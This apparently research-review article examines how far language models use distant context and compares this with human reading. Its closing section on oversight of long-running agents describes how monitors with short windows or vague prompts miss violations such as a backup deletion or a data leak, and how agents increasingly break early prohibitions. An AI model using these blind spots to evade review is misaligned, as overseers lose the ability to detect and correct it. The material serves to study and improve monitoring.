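In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) tested a related theory on ten pretrained models with up to 176 billion parameters. They measured the balance between attention and residual connections in each layer instead of assuming a constant *α*. In their account, the causal mask shifts influence towards the start of the text, while residual connections and position codes that favour nearby text shift it towards the end. Chowdhury's model is a special case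 of this theory, with even attention and constant mixing.

To match the measured profile, the influence predicted by Herasimchyk and colleagues would have to move by an average of 9% of the text's length. For an earlier theory without residual connections, the figure was 62%. They also changed the strength of attention in six models, and influence shifted in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons. These shifts are better evidence of a cause than a matching curve. But most of the measurements used texts of 256 tokens, and they leave the connection to retrieval accuracy for future work.

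### How far sliding windows can relay information

Stacked sliding-window layers, like those in Gemma 4, can relay information beyond a single window. If each window covers *W* positions, including the current one, the greatest distance that *L* layers can cover is

*L*(*W* − 1)

With 32 layers and a window of 512 tokens, the limit on reach is 16,352 tokens. DeLise and Cromelin (2026) point out in *Thinking Outside the Box* that this is the furthest a dependence can extend, and that useful information may not travel that far. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) notes that the practical reach grows much more slowly than the number of layers and favours recent tokens.

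DeLise and Cromelin tested the relay by limiting five open models to the keys and values of the latest 512 positions. Each text defined a secret code, continued with filler and ended by asking for the code. The researchers compared the model's scores for four possible answers, so guessing would give 25%. They moved the code back one token at a time until the final position could no longer attend to it directly:

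| Model | Code just out of direct reach | Code eight tokens further back |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 30% | Near chance |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35% | Near chance |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79% | 56% |
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 98% | 96% |

The models were almost always right when they had the whole text, so the failures came from the limit on what each model could keep, not from the question or the text. Later positions had stored some information about the code before the code was dropped, but Llama lost much of that information within a few tokens, far short of the theoretical limit of 16,352.

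Mistral and Muse Glimmer both have sliding windows in their original designs, so training with windows may teach a model to relay information. The five models also differ in size and training data, so a better test would be to train two models that differ only in whether they have windows. In normal use, Muse Glimmer doesn't have to relay information, because every fourth layer attends to the full text.

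A sliding window can also fail for reasons other than missing information. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) explains that performance collapses when the first few tokens leave the window, because models use them to absorb spare attention weight. Keeping those tokens available alongside the recent ones avoids the collapse, and if doing so restores accuracy, the model hadn't lost the evidence. In a version of the secret-code test with a shorter definition, all five models scored 100% when the words before the code had left the window but the code itself was still in direct reach. Losing the opening tokens therefore doesn't explain the drop in accuracy when the code left.

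### Position codes and recurrent states outside their trained range

A rotary position code can limit reach even when every layer attends to the whole text. Each pair of coordinates rotates by an angle *θ* per token and can rank distances only up to half a turn, or π/*θ* tokens. Wu and colleagues derive that if a task depends on distances up to *W*, the most useful rotation speed is π/*W*, the fastest speed that still ranks all those distances. On artificial data with *W* between 32 and 2,048 tokens, trained models followed this rule closely, with a fitted constant of 3.02 instead of 3.14. A model trained mostly on short dependencies will therefore rely on faster-rotating pairs, so the training text can limit how far back the model itself can reach.

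Slowing every rotation by half makes the model encode a distance of 2,000 tokens as it previously encoded 1,000. Wu and colleagues trained a small network on lists of eight pairs in which the answer was always in the fifth pair. The network could find it by attending either to the middle of the list or to a position a fixed distance back. On lists of 16 pairs, the unmodified network still attended at the same fixed distance, but slowing the rotations shifted its attention towards the middle.

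That shift hurts when the relevant distance stays fixed, as it does in arithmetic. Llama-2-7B, with its 4,096-token context window, did well on sums within that window and failed beyond it. Slowing the rotations let it solve some sums in longer texts but made it less accurate within the original window. At 16,000 tokens, its perplexity on the digits of the answers was about 16, worse than the 10 it would get by giving all ten digits equal probability.

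Recurrent networks have no context window in this sense, because they carry all earlier text in a state of fixed size. In the models that Buitrago Ruiz and Gu studied, each new token updates the state *h* roughly as follows:

*hₜ* = *Aₜhₜ*₋₁ + *Bₜxₜ*

Here *xₜ* is the new input, *Aₜ* determines how much of the old state remains, and *Bₜ* determines how the input enters it. The software can repeat this step indefinitely, but the state may drift until the model has to predict from values outside the range that occurred in training. In Mamba-2, a recurrent language model trained on texts of 2,048 tokens, the spread of the state's values was almost twice as large at token 8,192 as at token 2,048.

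### Learning to use distant text

A model may not learn to use distant text even when its design allows it. McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, using artificial languages in which nearby text is useless for prediction. They made streams of letters in groups of three. The first letter of each group was random, and a fixed rule determined the other two from it, such as moving one or two places along a six-letter alphabet.

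The researchers then interleaved the streams. For example, "abc" from one stream and "ace" from another become "aabcce". Adjacent letters come from different streams and carry no information about each other, so a model has to look two letters back. With *k* + 1 streams, the latest *k* letters never help, and the useful letter is *k* + 1 places back. For comparison, they put the same streams one after another, which kept the total information the same but made the useful letters adjacent.

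They trained the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on languages with *k* from 1 to 8. One letter in three is random, so the lowest possible loss is about (ln 6)/3, or 0.6 nats per letter. GPT-2's loss came within 1% of this minimum in every language. But it learned the interleaved languages more slowly than the comparison versions, and the delay generally grew with *k*. For these languages, distance slowed the model's learning but had little effect on how well it eventually predicted.

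*Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models* (Someya, Svete and colleagues, 2025) did find an effect on final performance. The researchers made 123 altered versions of a newspaper collection of about 5 million tokens by reversing or rearranging the words of each sentence according to fixed rules. Anyone who knows the rule can recover the original, so the total information stays the same, but the preceding few words become less informative about the next one.

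The researchers measured this local uncertainty as the average uncertainty about the next word given the previous *m* − 1 words. With three previous words, it was more than 50% higher after the most thorough rearrangement than in the original. Across all the versions, local uncertainty accounted for about 92% of the variation in final loss for both a small transformer and an LSTM. In a second experiment, with text generated by 225 random artificial grammars, the models also had worse final results on languages that were less locally predictable.

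McInnerney and colleagues suggest that the distribution of distances explains the disagreement. Ordinary text contains far more short dependencies than long ones, whereas each of their interleaved languages has only one distance. The difficulty of the rules could also matter. The most thorough rearrangement used a different order for each sentence length, so a model had to learn many orders from only 5 million tokens. The interleaved languages had six letters and about 80 million tokens of training text. If distant dependencies take longer to learn, a model with too little data might stop improving before it has learned them, and slower learning would then lead to a higher final loss.

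Both explanations are untested, and Someya and colleagues describe their result as a correlation. The longest dependency in the interleaved languages was only nine letters. These experiments can show that a preference for local information exists, but not how hard it is to learn a dependency across thousands of tokens.

### How training data extends the usable context

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* offers a reason why more data should lengthen reach. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance *n* between them, roughly as *n*⁻ᵝ. In a training set of *P* tokens, random variation hides any correlation smaller than about 1/√*P*. The longest distance at which a correlation still stands out is therefore proportional to

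*P*^(1/(2*β*))

The measured *β* was 0.88 for the generated stories and 0.94 for Wikipedia articles. At these values, doubling the usable context would take 3.4 times as much text for the stories and 3.7 times as much for Wikipedia. A tenfold increase would take 58 and 76 times as much, respectively.

The theory also predicts how quickly the overall loss falls with more data, without fitting any numbers to the models' loss curves. Those predictions matched the results for transformers trained on both collections. This supports the theory well within the range of the experiments, but the usable context in them reached only a few tens of tokens. On Wikipedia, the correlations followed a different power law beyond about 32 tokens. The paper leaves open whether the theory holds for current models, with their trillions of training tokens and contexts above 100,000 tokens.

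Extrapolating the formula for the stories from 30 tokens to the 90,000 between the backup rule and the deletion implies needing about 1.3 million times as much text, which isn't a credible estimate of what an agent needs. The formula concerns average correlations between pairs of tokens, which determine how much context benefits prediction. A model that learns to match a question with a passage at short distances may be able to do the same at longer ones without having detected correlations at those distances.

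### From an observed pattern to a cause

The pattern of a failure often suggests which comparison to run next:

| Observed pattern | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Different models' loss curves level off at the same context length, even with more training data | The text contains little useful information further back | Run the same models on text built to need distant information |
| One model's curve levels off earlier than the others' | That model's design or training | Train it on more data or longer documents and measure again |
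| Performance collapses just past the trained length | Position code or recurrent state outside its trained range | Train briefly on longer inputs, or on states that long inputs produce |
| Performance collapses when the opening tokens leave a sliding window | Loss of the tokens that absorb spare attention | Keep the first few tokens available |
| Accuracy falls only when the evidence leaves the window | Weak relay through later positions | Give the model the full text |
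| The model fails even with the evidence beside the question | The question or its scoring | Simplify the question and read the wrong answers |
| The loss barely improves, but the model answers questions about distant text | An average that hides the few tokens that matter | Score only the tokens that need distant text |

Mamba-2 matches the third row. Its perplexity on ordinary text rose sharply after position 2,048, the length of its training texts. Harder text at later positions could cause the same rise, so the first step is to check whether another model predicts the text at those positions well.

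Buitrago Ruiz and Gu effectively did this by giving the same models a little more training and testing them on the same text. They kept the training texts at 2,048 tokens but changed the state in which the model started. Normally it starts at zero, as if nothing came before. After 100 steps, about 0.02% of the original training, the results depended on how realistic the new starting states were:

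| Starting state | 370 million parameters | 780 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Slight improvement | No improvement | No improvement |
| Noise matched to the average and spread of real states | Large improvement | Large improvement | Still failed |
| Final state from a different text | Stable to 32,000 tokens | Stable to 32,000 tokens | Stable to 32,000 tokens |

The text wasn't the cause, because it had not changed. The basic design wasn't the cause either, because the same network worked after brief training. The three rows fit the explanation that the model had too little training on the states that long texts produce. Large state values can't be the whole problem, because the repaired models had larger values at almost every position.

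Stable perplexity doesn't show that a model uses distant text, because a model that used only the last 2,048 tokens could achieve it too. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu therefore hid a five-digit number in long texts and asked for it. After they fine-tuned the 780-million-parameter model for this task on texts of 2,048 tokens, starting from the matched noise, it found the number every time in texts of 256,000 tokens.

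## Comparing model reach with human dependency locality

Human readers tend to slow down at a verb when many words separate it from its subject, and psychologists often attribute this to limited working memory. Most of the human findings concern a handful of words inside one sentence, while a model's reach can extend over thousands of tokens, so the two aren't directly comparable. Some researchers have nonetheless described language models as having human-like or superhuman memory.

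### Dependency locality theory

A dependency is a grammatical link between two words, such as a verb and its subject, and its length is the number of words between them. The psycholinguist Edward Gibson proposed dependency locality theory in 1998. According to the theory, linking a new word to an earlier one takes more effort the further back the earlier word is. Gibson calls this effort "integration cost".

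Gibson counts distance in new discourse referents, the people, things and events that a sentence introduces, and not in words. Grodner and Gibson (2005), in *Consequences of the Serial Nature of Linguistic Input for Sentenial Complexity*, worked out the cost at each word of "The reporter who the photographer sent to the editor hoped for a story":

| Word | Cost | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | |
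| reporter | 1 | Introduces a person |
| who | 0 | |
| the | 0 | |
| photographer | 1 | Introduces a person |
| sent | 3 | 1 for the link to "photographer", which counts the sending itself, and 2 for the link to "who", which passes the photographer and the sending |
| to | 0 | |
| the | 0 | |
| editor | 1 | Introduces a person |
| hoped | 4 | The link to "reporter" passes the photographer, the sending and the editor, and counts the hoping itself |
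| for | 0 | |
| a | 0 | |
| story | 1 | Introduces a thing |

If the clause reads "who sent the photographer to the editor", the integration cost at "sent" falls from 3 to 1, because no other person comes between "who" and the verb, while the cost at "hoped" stays at 4. The theory therefore predicts that reading times will differ at "sent" but not at "hoped".

Grodner and Gibson tested this with 42 people, who pressed a key to reveal each word while a computer recorded the time between presses. The readers spent 422 milliseconds on "sent" in the first version and 355 in the second. They spent 401 and 404 milliseconds on "hoped". A rival explanation is that clauses like "who the photographer sent" are rare and readers slow down at anything unexpected. In that case they should have slowed down at "the photographer", where the unusual word order begins, but they read those two words about equally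 fast in both versions.

The theory fits reading times less well across different words. In the first version, "sent" has a lower integration cost than "hoped", yet readers spent longer on it. Integration cost accounted for 59% of the variation in reading time between short groups of words, but only 34% word by word. When Grodner and Gibson counted distance in words instead of referents, the figures dropped to 49% and 15%.

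A second experiment used 49 people and six types of sentence, with integration costs at the verbs ranging from 1 to 7. Integration cost accounted for 89% of the variation in reading time at the first verb. However, that figure was calculated from only six averages, and the effect of adding modifiers to a subject was reliable across readers but not across sentences. Adding an embedded clause gave stronger evidence, but it changes a sentence's structure as well as the distances between related words.

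### Natural reading

*Data from Eye-tracking Corpora as Evidence for Theories of Syntactic Processing Complexity* (Demberg and Keller, 2008) looked for the same effect in the Dundee Corpus, which records the eye movements of 10 people reading 51,000 words of newspaper text. Integration cost predicted reading times for nouns and verbs, which introduce most of the referents that the theory counts, but not for words in general. It was also uncorrelated with surprisal, and Demberg and Keller concluded that a complete theory would need both.

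Later evidence is just as mixed. *Dependency Resolution Difficulty Increases with Distance in Persian Separable Complex Predicates* adds Persian to the languages with distance slowdowns, which already included English, German, Chinese, Russian and Hindi. It also lists experiments in some of the same languages where greater distance made the verb easier to process. Both results can be right because the words in between also give the reader clues about which verb is coming. Whether these clues outweigh the slowdown depends on the sentence.

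In *Modeling Memory Effects in a Head-Final Language With Category Locality*, Isono, Kajikawa and colleagues (2026) argue that the problem lies in how researchers measure distance. They use combinatory categorial grammar, which can often merge everything read so far into a single unit. Memory load arises only when the reader has to hold two units that cannot yet merge. In "the reporter who the senator attacked", for example, the reader holds "the reporter who" separately from "the senator" until "attacked" joins them. In natural Japanese text, integration cost calculated this way predicted reading times, while the dependency-based version did not. Isono had found the same in English stories. Limited memory may therefore affect natural reading even if dependency length is a poor measure of that effect.

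Brain activity also provides some support. *Syntactic Complexity Phenomena Are Better Explained Without Empty Elements Mediating Long‐Distance Dependencies* cites a study by Shain and colleagues in which integration cost helped explain activity in the brain's language areas while people listened to stories.

Even when distance slows readers down, the slowdown isn't a simple sign of forgetting. *When High-Capacity Readers Slow Down and Low-Capacity Readers Speed Up* found that the readers with better working memory were the ones who slowed down. Perhaps readers lose no time on a difficult link between words if they fail to make it or don't try.

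### Word order across languages

Languages tend to keep linked words close together. English speakers would usually say "The editor sent back the story about the harbour fire" rather than "The editor sent the story about the harbour fire back", which puts six words between "sent" and "back". Gibson (2025) argues that a preference for short dependencies explains several regularities in word order across languages.

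Showing that dependencies are short requires a baseline. Gómez-Rodríguez, Christiansen and Ferrer-i-Cancho (2019), in *Memory limitations are hidden in grammar*, count neighbouring words as being at distance 1. If a sentence has *n* words in random order, the expected distance between two linked words is

(*n* + 1) / 3

The average distance between two words in a sentence of n words, taken over all possible pairs, is (n + 1)/3. In a three-word sentence, the pairs are at distances 1, 1 and 2, which average 4/3. For 20 words the average is 7. In real sentences, the distance between grammatically linked words averages less than 4.

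Random order is an easy baseline to beat, though, because no language allows it. Gómez-Rodríguez and colleagues also sampled about 16 billion artificial sentence structures. Some followed common grammatical restrictions, such as a ban on links that cross when drawn as arcs above the sentence. These restrictions alone brought the average distance below the random baseline, though not as far as in real sentences. They conclude that memory limits have shaped grammar itself, but the samples can't show why languages have these restrictions.

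Whatever the reason, the preference suits language models, which also learn local structure faster than distant structure.

### Surprisal with a fading memory

People read predictable words faster. *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages* (2023) found that surprisal predicted reading times in every language it tested, and those languages span five families. Integration cost has predicted reading times much less consistently.

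Ordinary surprisal assumes that the reader has every earlier word available. Futrell and colleagues proposed lossy-context surprisal, which drops this assumption and computes the word's probability from whatever remains in memory:

lossy-context surprisal = average of −log₂ *P*(word | what remains of the context)

Suppose the subject of a sentence raises the probability of the verb from 1/32 to 1/4. The verb's surprisal is then 2 bits for a reader who remembers the subject and 5 bits for one who has forgotten it. If readers remember the subject 90% of the time after one intervening word and 50% of the time after seven, the average surprisal rises from 2.3 to 3.5 bits. Distance here makes the verb harder to process by making it less predictable, so one mechanism could produce both the distance effect and the surprisal effect.

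Researchers can also apply this idea to language models by deleting part of a model's context and checking whether the resulting surprisals match people's reading times better.

### Putting people and models on one scale

Dependency length is the number of words between two grammatically linked words in a sentence. Model reach is measured in tokens across a whole document, where earlier text can matter without any grammatical link to the output. Human experiments usually measure how many milliseconds a longer dependency adds to reading time. Barenholtz's 1/*d* law concerns how well a model predicts, which those experiments don't measure.

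A fair comparison uses the same text, the same unit and the same kind of dependency:

1. Choose one kind of dependency, such as the link between a subject and its verb.
2. Write sets of sentences with the same subject and verb, and vary only the words between them.
3. Count distance in words for both people and models. If a model splits a word into several tokens, add up their surprisals.
4. Record how long people spend on the verb, and compute the model's surprisal at the same verb.
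5. Use separate texts to estimate how many milliseconds of reading time go with one bit of surprisal, and convert the model's surprisals into predicted times.
6. Plot observed and predicted times against distance.

The result shows whether distance increases processing difficulty equally for models and human readers. A reader who takes 20 milliseconds longer at a verb has usually still found its subject, so the result doesn't measure how far back either can reach.

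A researcher could measure reach by changing the distant word and checking whether readers and models respond. If "violinist" becomes "violinists" but the verb is still "leaves", a reader who has kept track of the subject should slow down at the verb, and the model's surprisal should rise. For both, the reach of the dependency would be the distance, in words, at which the response disappears. Word-swap integration windows work on the same principle. Few sentences are longer than a few dozen words, so testing longer distances requires a different kind of dependency, such as a second mention of a character, which should be plotted as a separate curve.

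### Results for matched sentences

Nusbaumer, de-Dios-Flores and colleagues (2026) carried out most of the six steps in *STRUCTURALCOST*. They had 475 people read sentences with zero, four or nine words between the subject and the main verb. "The violinist in the large orchestra leaves the stage", for example, has four. When the verb came directly after the subject, people spent an average of 490 milliseconds on it.

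The researchers computed surprisal with 11 models: three sizes each of GPT-2, Pythia (another transformer) and Mamba (a recurrent design), and two n-gram models, which predict each word from counts of short sequences. Only four of the 11 produced a usable conversion from bits to milliseconds. The table shows three of them, with all times in milliseconds relative to the sentences with no words in between:

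| Words between "violinist" and "leaves" | Number | People | N-gram model | Mamba-130M | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in the large orchestra | 4 | +22 | +1.0 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| that followed the conductor | 4 | +49 | 0.0 | −1.2 | −1.3 |
| that the conductor followed | 4 | +93 | +2.0 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| that followed the conductor that worked in the orchestra | 9 | +14 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
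| that the conductor that the whole orchestra admired followed | 9 | +63 | +1.7 | +0.3 | +0.4 |

Nusbaumer and colleagues estimate that each additional intervening word adds about 3 milliseconds to people's reading time. This average is rough, as the table shows. Four words can add 22 milliseconds or 93, depending on their grammar, and people read sentences with nine intervening words faster than the corresponding ones with four. The researchers suggest that readers may adapt to a structure they have already met in the sentence, but they leave this open. When they applied the same analysis to two collections of natural text, reading times at the main verb fell slightly with distance, which again suggests that the slowdown is hard to find outside controlled sentences.

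Some of the 93 milliseconds may come from the difficult verb "followed", immediately before "leaves", rather than from the link between "violinist" and "leaves". In this kind of experiment, a delay at one word often carries over to the next. Grodner and Gibson put a phrase between the two verbs for this reason, and with that phrase in place they found no difference at the main verb.

The models' predictions were far too small, and many had the wrong sign. The n-gram model came closest for the hardest four-word clause, but it uses sequences of only five tokens, so the subject was out of its range. Its predicted slowdown must come from the words just before the verb.

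The neural models were somewhat sensitive to structure. Their surprisal at the verb put the three four-word conditions in the same order as people's reading times. But dependency length still helped predict reading times after the researchers accounted for surprisal. They concluded that the models capture the predictive part of human reading but not the effort of retrieving the subject from memory.

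That conclusion is plausible, but it depends on the conversion from bits to milliseconds. If the separate texts gave too few milliseconds per bit, the predictions would be too small for any model. A missing slowdown also doesn't mean that a model handles the dependency worse, because a model that retrieved every subject perfectly need not become less certain of the verb with distance.

### Cutting the context to fit reading times

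Other studies use ordinary text and vary how much of it the model receives. To score a model, researchers predict reading times from basic properties such as word length and frequency, then add the model's surprisal and measure how much the prediction improves, in log-likelihood per word.

Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2022), in *Context Limitations Make Neural Language Models More Human-Like*, did this for English and Japanese eye-movement records. They compared surprisal based on the whole sentence so far with surprisal based on only the last few words. These are the English scores for GPT-2, multiplied by 1,000:

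| Model | Parameters | Whole sentence so far | One preceding word |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 117 million | 6.9 | 7.6 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345 million | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.6 billion | 5.6 | 7.4 |

All four models fitted reading times better when they had just one preceding word. The gain for GPT-2 XL is only 0.0018 nats per word, but it adds up to about 383 nats over the 212,649 measurements in the English data, far more than chance would produce. In Japanese, all three models the researchers trained also improved. In English, two small models they trained did about equally well with either amount of context.

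Kuribayashi and colleagues don't claim that readers use little beyond the previous word. They point out that removing context also makes a model less confident. Flattening its probabilities in some other way might improve the fit just as much. Eye movements may also reflect only the shallower parts of comprehension.

Readers could also be sensitive to common word pairs for reasons unrelated to forgetting. *Local word statistics affect reading times independently of surprisal* (2021) found that the probability of a word given the previous one or two words helped predict reading times even after accounting for full-context surprisal. A model that sees only the preceding word would capture this sensitivity to word pairs.

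The results by dependency length give little support to a memory explanation. If readers have to retrieve distant words linked to the current one, the full sentence should help most for words with long dependencies. Kuribayashi and colleagues found no such advantage in English. In Japanese, they found that the full sentence helped for words with moderately long dependencies but not for those with the longest.

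The longest context in that study, called "full", was also short: the current sentence up to the word in question, about 13 words on average in English. *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* (Kajikawa, Ai and colleagues, 2026) extended the test beyond the current sentence, using the four GPT-2 models, 28 context lengths from 1 to 1,023 tokens, and four English collections of reading times.

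In most of the measurements, the fit had a local peak at about 2 to 4 tokens of context, worsened until roughly 20 tokens, and then improved to its best at about 500 to 1,000. Kuribayashi and colleagues had therefore tested only the short end of this range, where shorter contexts do better.

The peak at 500 to 1,000 tokens does not show where human reach ends, because longer texts might have produced a later peak. GPT-2 accepts only 1,024 tokens, and documents in the three longer collections averaged between 707 and 1,237 tokens. Kajikawa and colleagues also tried models with 2,048-token windows on one collection, but its longest document had only 1,359 tokens. In the fourth collection, where texts averaged 60 tokens, the advantage of longer context was less consistent.

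### Why longer context improves the fit

Kajikawa and colleagues suspected that longer context helps because it lets a model keep track of who and what a text is about. In "Mary pushed Sue. The poor girl…", a reader who links "the poor girl" to Sue can better predict what comes next.

To test this, they replaced mentions of people and things that appeared more than once with pronouns throughout the context, so a named character might become "he". In a control version, they replaced only those mentioned once. The two versions changed similar numbers of tokens, 22,695 and 21,640. When a replaced word was the one to predict, they restored the original, so only its context differed.

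Hiding the repeated references reduced the predictive power of GPT-2 small's surprisal by 16.5% to 42.4% at the longest context, depending on the measurement. The control usually reduced it less. These percentages are shares of the total predictive power, including what a short context already provides, so they don't show how much of the gain from longer context was lost.

The results also don't show that the model was tracking characters. Replacing a character's name each time also removes a repeated word, and repetition alone can improve predictions. The control can't separate these two explanations because it removes only things that the text doesn't mention again. A better control would keep the references clear but vary the wording, for example by calling the same person "the hunter", "the stranger" and "the tall man".

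Distant text may make names far more predictable for GPT-2 than for human readers. Longer context reduced the model's surprisal most for proper nouns, but it didn't reliably improve the fit between surprisal and reading times for those words. The clearest improvements in fit included ordinary nouns and verbs.

### Brain recordings

Brain recordings offer a measure that doesn't depend on eye movements or key presses. In *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025) used magnetic recordings of brain activity from three people who listened to 10 hours of audiobooks. For each of nine layers in a model, they found the time after the start of a word when brain activity best matched that layer, then correlated these times with layer depth. A correlation near 1 means that deeper layers match later brain activity.

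With Llama-3.2-3B, this correlation rose from 0.19 without context to 0.93 with 1,000 words, and the gains slowed considerably after 50 words. This conflicts with the idea that a model becomes more like a person when it has less context. But only the model's context changed, while the recordings stayed the same, so the result doesn't show that listeners were using words from 1,000 words earlier. The longer context may have given the model a better representation of the current topic, which a listener could also have without remembering the words that established it.

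*Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* examines which words in the context matter. Eight people read a chapter of a Harry Potter novel in a brain scanner, one word every half second. The researchers predicted the readers' brain activity from a model's internal vectors, then used gradient-based attribution to trace the predictions back to individual words. They did the same for the model's next-word predictions.

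The two tasks relied on largely different words, with only 10 to 20% overlap between the words that received the top 10% of attribution for each task. Next-word prediction depended more on grammatical cues, while brain prediction depended more on meaning and story elements such as characters and actions.

For next-word prediction, the influential words were concentrated at both ends of the context, which was at least 640 words long for most of the chapter, while for brain prediction they formed a broader peak near the end. In six of seven models, brain prediction relied more heavily on recent words than next-word prediction did. The exception was Llama-3.2-1B, whose vectors matched brain activity best.

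This is only indirect evidence that human memory is more local, because the attributions pass through the model. They show which words the model's vectors needed to match the brain activity, not which words the brain retained. If a reader remembered a detail from the start of the chapter but the model's vectors didn't contain it, the method couldn't detect that memory. The timing is also coarse, which could itself broaden the peak near the end. The scanner took one image every two seconds, four words appeared in that time, and the main analysis combined four images.

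### Human-like and superhuman memory

When researchers in this field call a model human-like, they often mean that its surprisal fits reading times, which is weak evidence about memory. Across all words in their sentences, Nusbaumer and colleagues found correlations between 0.51 and 0.53 for every model, from n-gram models limited to five tokens to a transformer with 12 billion parameters. Most of the agreement comes from word frequency and word length, which any of these models can capture regardless of reach. Only the stricter test, at a verb four words from its subject, separated the two kinds of model. There the correlation fell to about 0.15 for the n-gram models and to between 0.31 and 0.39 for the neural models.

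The claim that models are superhuman starts from the opposite observation, that larger models predict text better but often predict reading times worse. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (2022) examined why this happens. Kajikawa and colleagues summarise an explanation from Oh and Linzen, who argue that the models store too many facts and have a lossless short-term memory, so they assign low surprisal to words that surprise people.

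The GPT-2 scores give some support to the claim about memory. With the whole sentence as context, GPT-2 small fitted reading times better than GPT-2 XL by 1.3 points, but with one preceding word the difference was only 0.2 points. Larger models therefore fit worse mainly because of how they use context. But they may extract more from the same context because they learned more in training, rather than because they retain more of that context. The trend also has exceptions. Kajikawa and colleagues found that, on the collection with the most words, GPT-2 medium consistently fitted reading times better than GPT-2 small.

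"Lossless" describes what a transformer stores better than what it can use. With full attention, the vectors for every earlier token remain available, but current models still fell to chance on StateBench's running totals by 64,000 tokens. By contrast, GPT-6 Astra took about ten seconds to retrieve a planted fact from a text that no person could have read in that time. Whether a model's memory is superhuman depends on the task, and its fit to human reading times doesn't settle the question for any task.

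The context length that best fits a reader can understate or overstate how much text they remember, so it can rank two readers' memories in the wrong order. A reader with a perfect memory might move their eyes faster over familiar word pairs. A model that uses only one preceding word could fit that reader best, even though the reader could recite the whole chapter. Another reader might forget the wording of each page almost immediately but keep a good sense of the plot. A model with 1,000 tokens of context could fit that reader best, because the plot makes the next words more predictable.

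Measuring how far back people remember requires asking them about what they read. A researcher could give people and models the same novel, stop at the same points, and ask the same questions about details 100, 1,000 and 10,000 words back. Reading times from the same people would show whether they slow down when they forget a detail or when they recall it. Nusbaumer and colleagues asked comprehension questions, but because of a programming error they kept only each person's overall score, so their data can't show whether reading a verb slowly went with a wrong answer.

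## Testing claims about oversight of long-running agents

Measurements of reach don't show how much of an agent's record a monitor needs, or how much it can review in one pass. A monitor may need more than a short stretch of the record even if most predictions depend only on nearby text, and a model that can find a planted fact among a million tokens may still be unable to review a million-token record in one pass. Some researchers have tested agents and monitors directly, though mostly on much shorter records.

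### Why nearby text isn't enough

Vakilian and colleagues found that 75% to 80% of confident, correct predictions needed no more than the last 96 tokens. That figure counts every token equally, but the decisions that matter can be a tiny share of an agent's record. Suppose a plan near the start of a 90,000-token record determines 50 later choices, such as which server to update next, and each choice is one token. Those choices make up less than 0.06% of the record. Even if the agent followed the plan perfectly, the 99th percentile of context lengths would barely change. The short-context result therefore can't show that agents are unable to follow long plans.

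It can't justify a short monitoring window either. In the backup example, a monitor that judges the deletion from the preceding 10,000 tokens gets identical input under the strict rule, which the deletion breaks, and the lenient one, which permits it. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives the general limit for any monitor:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of violations the monitor flags and the share of harmless cases it lets through. The total variation distance (TV) is 0 if violations and harmless cases produce the same inputs equally often and 1 if they never produce the same input. TV is 0 for the two versions of the backup record with the short window, so even a perfect reasoner would have a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

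Developers could fix this example by giving the monitor the rules along with every window. But the monitor still wouldn't see events from before the window. If an engineer had confirmed the new copy at token 30,000, the monitor would have the strict rule but not the confirmation, and it would flag a deletion that the rule permits.

### Why finding a planted fact isn't enough

High retrieval scores at a million tokens or more come from tests whose questions tell the model what to look for. A monitor usually has only a general instruction to flag misconduct. The evidence may consist of two actions that are harmless on their own, and a record with 1,000 actions contains 499,500 pairs.

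Xu measured how much knowing what to check helps a monitor. In the experiment, a service held data for several customers, and the monitor read one short exchange and decided whether the reply leaked another customer's data. In the easiest version, the leaked value was obviously the wrong kind of data, such as a blood type in place of a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every leak without a false alarm. Nine language models averaged 60.9% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

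Xu then added an instruction to check whether the value was of the right kind for the field. The average for the seven models tested on both versions rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. The exchanges were only two lines long, so distance did not cause the failures. The models could do the check but mostly didn't do it unprompted. They were fairly old, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the original prompt was very brief. A current monitor with a careful prompt would probably do better, but a prompt can name only the problems its writer anticipates.

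*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a test that comes closer to open-ended review. Monitors have to find consequential decisions that the task's requirements left open, and point to the evidence. One part uses real programming sessions in which the user later gave feedback on a decision the agent had made. The test gives the monitor only the history before that feedback, then uses the feedback to check its answer.

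Open-ended search seems to get harder in long records. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) tested methods for finding the critical error in an agent's failed attempt at a task. The accuracy of existing methods fell from 35–50% on short records to below 15% on long ones, while the paper's own method stayed above 20%. Longer records have more steps to choose from, so some of this decline would occur even if the models used their context equally well at both lengths.

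### Whether agents keep to early instructions

The agent also has to apply text from far back in its context, which keeps growing as it works. Gamage (2026) tested this in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, using 12 models on a scripted debugging job. On the second turn, each model read a policy file with eight formatting rules. Three required something, such as an incident number in every response, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed report on the incident, and software checked the report against every rule.

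Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 but 33% at turn 16, though it included the required incident number every time. Nemotron Super 120B and Qwen 3.5 397B also kept following a requirement while increasingly breaking the ban, whereas Gemma 4 31B obeyed nearly every rule at every depth. The other eight models have no rule-by-rule results. The longest of the 4,416 trials reached about 35,000 tokens, so these failures happened well inside the models' context windows.

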